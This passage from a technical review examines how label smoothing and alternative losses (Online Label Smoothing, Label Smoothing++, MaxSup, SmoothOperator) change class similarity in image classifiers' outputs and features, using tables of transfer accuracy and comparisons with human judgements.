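They then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its features for eight other datasets, and measured the accuracy. The accuracies for three of those datasets are below, in per cent. Cars contains photographs of different car models, and Pets contains photographs of different cat and dog breeds.

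| Loss | ImageNet | R² | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 77.0 | 0.349 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 75.0 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra weight decay | 77.7 | 0.572 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
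| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Every alternative to plain hard labels made the clusters tighter, and label smoothing tightened them the least. All but squared error also made the network significantly more accurate on ImageNet. But tighter clusters usually came with features that worked less well for other tasks, and the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy across the nine losses was −0.93.

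Pets is the exception, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that tight clusters suit the classes a network was trained on but lose detail that other classes need. They also trained a new final layer on frozen features to recognise the original 1,000 classes, and hard-label features gave the worst results, which supports their conclusion.

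Varying the temperature τ in cosine softmax isolates the effect of class separation more cleanly. This temperature divides the cosines during training and is separate from the distillation temperature T. Ignoring the biases, a logit gap of 9.1, the optimum for label smoothing on ImageNet, requires a difference between the cosines of 0.09 at τ = 0.01 and 0.73 at τ = 0.08. At the higher τ, the features therefore have to line up much more closely with their own class's template.

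| Training temperature τ | ImageNet | R² | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 |

As τ rose from 0.05 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6% while accuracy on Cars fell by 12.9 points. Two networks can therefore be equally good at the task they were trained on but differ greatly in how much other information their features provide.

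However, R² doesn't measure whether similar classes stay close together. If every class were fully collapsed, R² would be 1 whether cat lay next to dog or all classes were equally far apart. The poor transfer results are evidence that detail about individual pictures is lost, which may include the resemblances that make up image-level similarity, but they are weaker evidence about class-level similarity.

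Kornblith and colleagues also tracked class separation during training. With hard labels, it peaked early and then fell, while with the other losses it levelled off or kept rising. Ordinary hard-label training on ImageNet therefore does not move steadily towards neural collapse, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that longer training alone barely changed their metric. Data augmentation improved accuracy without changing class separation much. This doesn't contradict the large effect of CutMix, because Shen and colleagues measured probabilities on new pictures, while R² measures class separation in the features of training pictures.

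### Where the losses differ inside the network

The choice of loss mainly affects the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks using centred kernel alignment, which gives a high score if two networks represent the same pairs of pictures as alike in a given layer, even if their individual features differ. ResNet-50 networks trained with the nine losses differed consistently only in the last third of the network, from about the thirteenth block of layers.

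In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of feature values were above zero with hard labels, compared with fewer than 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error.

This explains why the choice of loss hardly matters when engineers retrain the whole network for a new task. After such fine-tuning, average accuracy over the eight datasets was 86.2% for hard labels, 86.3% for label smoothing and 85.6% for squared error. Fine-tuning changes the last layers a lot. The losses have little effect on the earlier layers, which evidently still provide features useful for the new tasks. A student that learns only from a teacher's outputs has no access to those earlier layers.

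### Soft labels from the network's own predictions

Several methods keep the idea of a soft label but replace its uniform part. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, proposed Online Label Smoothing, which builds one soft label for each class during training. After each pass through the data, it averages the network's outputs for all the pictures of a class that the network classified correctly. That average, s, becomes part of the target for the next pass:

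target = h × hard label + (1 − h) × s

where h is the weight on the hard label. In the first pass, s is uniform. On CIFAR-10, the soft label for cat gave other animals more probability than vehicles.

All cat images share one target, so this method pulls their outputs together, much as label smoothing does. But the target can keep the average resemblance between cats and dogs. In the earlier decomposition, the method discourages the image-specific part, δ, and preserves the class average, μ. In plots, the features formed tighter and more distinct clusters than with hard labels or ordinary smoothing. Compared with hard labels, the method raised accuracy by 1.57 points for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and by 1.4 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

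A weakness of the method is that its formula can turn soft labels into hard ones over repeated passes. If the network matched its targets exactly, the next s would equal the current target, and the total probability of the wrong classes would be multiplied by 1 − h at every pass. With h = 0.5 and ten classes, it would fall from 0.9 to less than 0.001 after ten passes. Networks that can't fit their targets so well would be partly protected.

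Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, observed this collapse on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Their own method prevents it by fixing the probability of the correct class:

target = (1 − α) × hard label + α × C

Here C is a list of probabilities for the wrong classes that add up to 1. Each class has its own C, which the method learns during training. With α = 0.1, the correct class always gets 0.9.

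The method trains the network on H(target, p), where p is the network's output, with C fixed, and trains C on H(p, target) with the network fixed. The order of the arguments is reversed for C because minimising H(target, p) would make C put all its weight on the most probable wrong class. H(p, target) is lowest when C is proportional to the network's average probabilities for the wrong classes. If those averages for dog pictures are 0.08 for cat, 0.015 for cow and 0.005 for car, the best C is 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the new target is (0.9, 0.08, 0.015, 0.005).

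This target equals the average output, so it gives the network no reason to change the pattern, even if cat and car had swapped places. The method can therefore preserve an order that the network has found, but cannot correct it. C starts out uniform, so a sensible order has to come from the pictures.

The learned lists look sensible. On CIFAR-10, the list for dog gives cat a relatively high probability. Animals-10N contains five pairs of easily confused animals, and the network consistently gave the most probability to the other animal in the pair.

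Chhabra and colleagues also compared the layout of the classes on FashionMNIST. Hard labels produced loose clusters, while ordinary smoothing produced tight clusters at equal distances. Label Smoothing++ produced tight clusters whose distances resembled those from hard labels. On the training images, ordinary smoothing also made the outputs for the wrong classes nearly equal, while Label Smoothing++ kept them unequal. Tight clustering and equal spacing are therefore separate effects, and the uniform target produces the equal spacing. The evidence is visual and comes from one dataset, but it agrees with the derivation from the loss.

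The gains in accuracy are modest. In seven image tests for which Chhabra and colleagues trained all the networks themselves, Label Smoothing++ beat ordinary smoothing by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Yuan and colleagues' method gives all wrong classes equal targets, and Online Label Smoothing beat it by only 0.1 points on average, so adding class similarity doesn't guarantee a clear improvement.

Their distillation results test the effect on teachers. The table gives the accuracy of students in per cent.

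| Dataset | Teacher and student | Hard-label teacher | Smoothed teacher | Label Smoothing++ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 to ResNet18 | 78.67 | 79.40 | 79.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 to ResNet34 | 79.09 | 80.15 | 80.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 to ResNet50 | 80.83 | 81.15 | 81.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 to ShuffleNet | 72.51 | 71.70 | 72.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 to ShuffleNet | 66.56 | 66.58 | 66.89 |
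| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet101 to ShuffleNet | 66.39 | 66.74 | 67.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet121 to ShuffleNet | 66.39 | 66.80 | 67.43 |

Students of Label Smoothing++ teachers did better than students of smoothed teachers in all seven cases, by 0.4 points on average. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with artificial teachers, class-level similarity added a similar 0.43 points on CIFAR-100. The Label Smoothing++ teachers were also more accurate, which may account for some of their students' advantage.

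Neither method preserves differences between two pictures of the same class. Adelöw and colleagues' method does, by giving every training picture its own target. The target starts as the hard label with a weight of 1,000. After each pass, the method multiplies the accumulated weight by 0.95 and adds the network's latest output with a weight of 1. The hard label therefore makes up 81% of the target after 50 passes and 23% after 100.

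On CIFAR-100, this raised a DenseNet-169's accuracy from 76.6% to 79.5%. On CIFAR-10, it strengthened the similarities in the class averages, and individual pictures deviated more from those averages. Softer outputs would produce some of this extra variation because they leave more probability to divide among the wrong classes, so the increase doesn't prove that the variation is meaningful.

### Changing where the penalty falls

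*MaxSup* keeps the uniform treatment of the wrong classes but changes what happens when the network makes a mistake. Label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to the hard-label loss:

α × (z_correct − z_average)

where z_average is the mean of all the logits. This discourages overconfidence when the correct class has the highest logit. But suppose the network mistakes a cat for a fox, with logits of 5 for cat, 7 for fox, 2 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The penalty still pushes the cat logit down and the fox logit up, which makes the mistake worse. MaxSup replaces z_correct with the highest logit, so in this case the penalty pushes fox down and cat up.

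The paper reports that MaxSup preserves more variation within classes than label smoothing, and improves both ImageNet accuracy and transfer to other tasks. But on any picture the network classifies correctly, the correct logit is the highest, so the two penalties are identical. A network that fits all its training pictures would therefore have the same optimum under MaxSup as under label smoothing, with every wrong class tied. Any benefit for class similarity must come from pictures the network gets wrong during training, of which ImageNet has many.

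Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, vary the strength of smoothing from picture to picture. They subtract the correct class's probability from that of its strongest rival to get a margin u, then set the strength to

α_i = 2α × sigmoid(−a × u)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a controls how much the strength varies. With α = 0.3 and a = 3, a clear picture with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.05 for its rival gets a strength of 0.56. A tie gets 0.30, and a mistake with a margin of 0.5 gets 0.11. Clear pictures therefore have the softest targets, whereas a teacher's outputs are usually softest for ambiguous ones.

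The smoothed part is still uniform, so the targets contain no information about which classes are alike. Bahavan and colleagues want compact, well-separated clusters because empty space between clusters makes it easier to recognise when a picture belongs to none of the known classes. Their method produced tighter, more widely spaced clusters on datasets of birds, aircraft and cars. Accuracy on the known classes rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 1.8 points, although many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

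### Similarity from the names of classes

In the methods so far, any class similarity in the targets comes from the network. *Complexity Induction* (Abramov, 2026) instead took it from the spelling of class names. The pictures were simple shapes in 12 classes, with names such as "red-circle" and "blue-triangle". The similarity of two names is the number of letters in their shared words divided by the number of letters in all their distinct words. For red-circle and red-triangle, this is 3/17, or 0.18. Names with no word in common have a similarity of zero.

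In the targets, the correct class has a value of 1 and every other class has a value equal to its similarity to the correct one, all divided by their total. Abramov left two classes out of training, such as red circles and yellow triangles, and tested whether the network could still recognise them. With hard labels, its accuracy on these classes was 0%. With the name-based targets, it classified 70.8% of red circles and 56.7% of yellow triangles correctly, averaged over 80 runs.

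The reason is much the same as in the MNIST experiment without 3s. A name-based target gives the red-circle class some probability when the image is a blue circle or a red triangle but none when it is a yellow rectangle, so the network can learn that redness and roundness both count towards that class. But the results were unreliable. In a second test, the network recognised 41.9% of green circles but only 0.2% of blue triangles.

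These targets only partly test whether a network will adopt a similarity that isn't visual. The shared words name colours and shapes, so classes with similar names also look alike, and only the letter counts are arbitrary. In a red circle's target, blue-circle counts as 2.6 times as similar as red-triangle because "circle" is a longer word than "red". Abramov measured accuracy on the missing classes and didn't report whether the network's outputs reproduced such ratios.

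In a follow-up experiment, Abramov trained a network on hard labels, froze its features and retrained only the final layer on the name-based targets. Accuracy on the two missing classes averaged 77% in the first test and 41% in the second, similar to or better than training the whole network on those targets. This suggests that much of the structure was already in the hard-label features, which separated colour from shape, and that the new targets mainly trained the final layer to use that separation.

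Abramov improved the features by adding copies of training pictures with wrong labels, chosen more often from classes with similar names. After the same retraining of the final layer, average accuracy rose to 91% and 61%. With wrong labels chosen at random, it was 61% and 43%, so the choice of wrong labels mattered. A test of whether a network can learn a similarity that contradicts the pictures would need to shuffle the names among the classes, so that red circles shared a word with blue triangles, and then check whether the outputs followed the names.

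## What the erasure shows about class relations in a network

Maps of classes drawn from a trained network usually look convincing, with cats near dogs and trucks near cars. Label smoothing can flatten much of that arrangement without making the network less accurate, so the arrangement depends partly on training. The evidence doesn't support the further conclusion that the network never contained such relations and that people read them into the map.

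### The argument step by step

1. Researchers read relations between classes from a network's outputs or last-layer features.
2. Label smoothing changes those relations greatly, while accuracy stays nearly the same.
3. Accuracy therefore doesn't require the relations to appear in those places.
4. A relation that does appear there depends partly on how the network was trained.

Evidence that smoothing changes the relations is enough to support the conclusion about training. If two networks differ only in their training targets, and one shows a relation that the other lacks, the targets helped to produce that relation. Equal accuracy rules out the explanation that the smoothed network learned less about the pictures. It also means that a high test score is not evidence that a network shows any particular relation.

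The experiments show that accuracy doesn't require class relations as strong as those in hard-label networks, but none of them produced an equally accurate network with no trace of similarity on new pictures. Smoothing comes close to complete erasure only on training pictures, and smoothed networks still tend to confuse new pictures with similar classes.

Adelöw and colleagues describe a network as a sensor that takes repeated readings of a picture's true class probabilities. In those terms, label smoothing changes the sensor but not the picture, so the loss of class similarities from the network's outputs doesn't prove that there were none to measure.

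### Relations that recur from network to network

The CIFAR-100 superclasses appear in the outputs and templates of networks trained without them, which suggests that people aren't just reading relations into these maps. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, found a similar match with WordNet. They trained six networks of different designs on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and measured the cosine between every pair of class templates. After 200 passes through the data, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer had almost the same pattern of similarities, with one large block for animals and another for artefacts.

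The networks also tended to mistake a class for one similar to it in WordNet. Filus and Żarski ranked the classes by their WordNet similarity to the correct one and scored each mistake by the rank of the wrong answer, from 1 for the most similar class to 0 for the least. Late in training, the average score was about 0.75, whereas random mistakes would average about 0.5.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) compared the templates of pretrained ImageNet models and found similar groups of classes in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The classes had different neighbours in a map made from their names alone, using the text encoder of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The templates therefore seem to reflect more than the meanings of the names.

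These results are hard to explain if the relations are only a viewer's interpretation. But a relation that recurs across networks can still depend on training, because all these networks learned from the same kind of labelled pictures. Four of the networks that Filus and Żarski trained had almost the same accuracy but matched WordNet to different degrees. The cause is unclear because the networks differed in both design and training recipe. For example, only the transformers used CutMix. The match with WordNet also peaked after about 25 passes through the training data and then fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving for another 25 to 75 passes.

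Groupings of individual pictures are less stable. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks from three random starts and clustered pictures by their features. The three runs had similar overall clustering scores, but in most layers they grouped different pictures together. Two networks with similar scores therefore may not contain the same relations.

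### Human labels for blurry pictures

Human judgements provide a standard that doesn't depend on WordNet or a second network. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked 2,571 people to sort the CIFAR-10 test pictures into the ten classes. Their 511,400 answers, about 51 for each picture, make up CIFAR-10H, the dataset that Kudo later used. If 46 people call a blurry picture a cat and five call it a dog, its human label is 0.90 for cat and 0.10 for dog.

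Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on hard labels and trained them further on 9,000 of these pictures, using different kinds of labels. They measured the cross-entropy between the human labels and the networks' outputs on the remaining 1,000 pictures, rotating the split so that every picture was used for testing. Lower cross-entropy means a closer match to the human labels.

| Network | Before further training | Hard labels | Mixup | Human labels, class average | Human labels, each picture |
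|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| ResNeXt | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Human labels for each picture gave the best fit for all four networks, better than the class averages. People's disagreements therefore contain information about individual images, as well as about classes, that hard-label training didn't supply. Averaging the outputs of all eight hard-label networks in the study lowered the value only to 0.41.

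Part of the improvement comes from lower confidence, which reduces cross-entropy whenever people disagree. Mixup blends random pairs of pictures and their labels, so its targets are soft but contain no information about which classes are alike. It still improved the DenseNet's fit more than the class-average human labels did. Peterson and colleagues also compared the networks' second choices with people's, which depends much less on confidence. Networks trained on human labels did about 5% better on this measure than networks trained on hard labels. The pattern that hard labels produce therefore differs from the human one, but none of the comparisons included label smoothing.

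Human labels are too coarse to check very small probabilities. With 51 answers per picture, the smallest share above zero is about 0.02, so the labels can't show whether a network is right to rank a class at one in a million above another at one in a billion. People also agree about most of the pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gave more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1.

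### Which loss agrees best with people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared training losses directly. They used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people who picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. For a network, they computed the cosine similarity between its representations of each pair of pictures and counted the picture left out of the most similar pair as the odd one out.

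Guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time. Because people disagree with one another, the highest possible match is about 67.2%. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks that Kornblith and colleagues had trained with different losses. Each result uses either logits or penultimate features, whichever matched people's choices better.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Match with people |
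|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 76.9% | 50.9% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 51.1% |
| Dropout | 77.4% | 51.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |

The hard-label network covered 52% of the distance between guessing and the highest possible match. The smoothed network covered only 37%, although it was slightly more accurate on ImageNet. This is good evidence that smoothing removes resemblances that people recognise, and that the hard-label network contained them. However, each loss has only one figure, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

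Cosine softmax clusters the classes much more tightly than label smoothing, yet it matched human judgments best, so tight clusters don't explain why label smoothing lowered the match. The uniform target is a more likely cause, but it can't be the only one, because the logit penalty sets no such target and also lowered the match.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested superclasses as a standard, using sets of three CIFAR-100 pictures, two from one superclass and one from another. Networks' ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy at finding the odd one out, but only 0.10 with their agreement with the human choices. A network can therefore improve at separating superclasses without agreeing more with people, so superclasses are a weak test of finer relations.

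### What the features still contain

Smoothing may only hide class relations from the outputs, since the choice of loss hardly affects the earlier layers. To look for hidden relations, Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human choices to learn a linear transformation that reweights and mixes the penultimate features, then tested it on pictures of other objects. The transformation raised the hard-label network's match with human choices from 50.9% to 56.0% and narrowed the differences between networks trained with different losses.

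The effect was larger for one version of CLIP. Its match rose from 46.7%, which was lower than the hard-label ResNet-50's, to 60.6% after the transformation. Raw features can therefore contain much more information than the distances between them show.

This is a strong objection to the idea that erased relations were never there, but it doesn't refute the claim that the relations depend on training. Even after the transformation, two ResNet-152 networks from different sources matched people 50.7% and 56.0% of the time, and the one with the lower match was more accurate on ImageNet. The transformation also uses human choices to pick out the useful features, so it shows that the information is available but not that the network uses it to classify pictures.

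*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used a larger set of 4.70 million human answers. In preliminary experiments, it found a trade-off between matching human similarity judgments and keeping the features useful for other tasks, so it added a penalty to preserve the original relations between nearby pictures.

### When a secondary probability is not resemblance

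A relation can recur in many networks, and even agree with human judgement, without being a resemblance between two kinds of object.

If a network gives pictures of birds some probability of airplane because of the sky, the relation comes from the background, and a picture of a bird on a branch might not show it. Even the confusion of cats with dogs may come partly from colour. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and on versions with rearranged pixels, and reports strong confusion between cats and dogs. Rearranging the pixels keeps a picture's colours but destroys any shape a person could recognise.

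A network may give "ball" a substantial probability for a photograph of a dog with a ball, although dogs don't look like balls, because it has detected an object that the label omits. Filus and Żarski found late mistakes of this kind, including a picture in which other objects overwhelmed a tiny ant. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a study of 11 networks in which objects that belong together, such as bicycles and helmets, had more similar features than unrelated objects.

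Some labels overlap, such as wok and pan, which Filus and Żarski give as an example of minor mislabelling. Smoothing preserves the link between such classes, as it does when the same picture is labelled both dog and cat. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, if nearly identical pictures were labelled wok half the time and pan the other half, the network would still give wok and pan each a probability about 4,500 times as high as that of any other class.

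Finally, a tiny logit may contain only random traces of the starting weights.

Perfect smoothing would treat these cases differently from one another, but not in a way that separates resemblance from the rest.

| Cause of the secondary probability | Training pictures with perfect smoothing | Retraining from another random start |
|---|---|---|
| Cats look like foxes | Disappears | Should return |
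| Birds and airplanes share a sky | Disappears | Should return |
| A ball lies beside the dog | Disappears | Should return |
| Wok and pan overlap as labels | Survives | Should return |
| Random traces in a tiny logit | Disappears | Should change |

Label smoothing can remove a real resemblance between classes along with the noise, and keep a relation that is only an accident of labelling. Whether a relation survives smoothing is therefore a poor test of whether it is real. Retraining the network can expose noise, but it can't distinguish a resemblance between classes from a background their images share. That requires changing the images, for example by pasting a bird onto a different background.

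### DarkSight, a map drawn from outputs

*Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) introduced DarkSight, which turns a classifier's outputs into a two-dimensional map. It gives each picture a point and trains a very simple student model to predict the classifier's probabilities from that point alone. Training adjusts the student and the points together, so pictures with similar probabilities tend to end up near each other.

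The researchers mapped 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that were not used to train their network, a VGG16 with 94% accuracy. Animals formed one group and vehicles another, linked only by a curve from airplane to bird. Across 38 pictures on the curve that the network was uncertain about, the probability shifted smoothly from one class to the other. Maps made with t-SNE crowded the same pictures into a small area, which hid the transition.

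On this curve, the map represents the outputs faithfully. But the best position for a picture depends only on its probabilities, so the map can't show whether the curve comes from wings or from sky. Anything in the training recipe that affects those probabilities can also change the map.

If the same map were drawn for a perfectly smoothed network with α = 0.1, each class would shrink to a single point, because every training picture would have an output of 0.91 for its own class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Ten points in a plane can't all be equally far apart, so some classes would have to be neighbours. But the outputs would favour no pair, and swapping the names of two classes would give an equally good map. The neighbours would depend on the random start of the drawing, so their closeness would not show that the classes were similar.

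Xu and colleagues drew their map several times and found almost the same split between animals and vehicles each time, so the split is unlikely to be an accident of how one map was drawn. But redrawing the map doesn't test whether a newly trained network would have the same relations between classes. Xu and colleagues also warn that two classes are sometimes neighbours on the map even though the network doesn't often confuse them.

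DarkSight also provides a confidence measure, which label smoothing would weaken. Suppose one picture gets 0.95 for cat and 0.03 for dog, and another gets 0.95 for cat and 0.03 for airplane. Xu and colleagues suggest trusting the second prediction less because its pattern is unusual. A network that fit its smoothed labels perfectly would give both pictures the same output, so the measure would rate them equally. A real smoothed network would probably keep some of these differences on new pictures.

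### How to check a map of classes

These results suggest several checks for anyone who reads relations from such a map.

- Find out how the network was trained, including the dataset, the loss, the value of α, the length of training and any mixing of pictures. The best comparison is a second network that differs only in its loss.
- Draw the map at several temperatures, because one can hide relations that another reveals, as with the CIFAR-100 superclasses. To compare a smoothed network with a hard-label one, match the softness of their outputs.
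- Map training pictures and new pictures separately. A network can place all classes at nearly equal distances on the first and still confuse cats with dogs on the second.
- Compare the outputs with the penultimate features and earlier layers. A relation missing from the outputs may still exist in the features.
- Retrain the network from several random starts, and draw each network's map more than once. If a relation changes between drawings of one network, the drawing is unreliable. If it changes only between networks, it depends on the random start of training.
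- Edit some of the pictures. If the link between bird and airplane disappears when the sky does, it was a relation between backgrounds.
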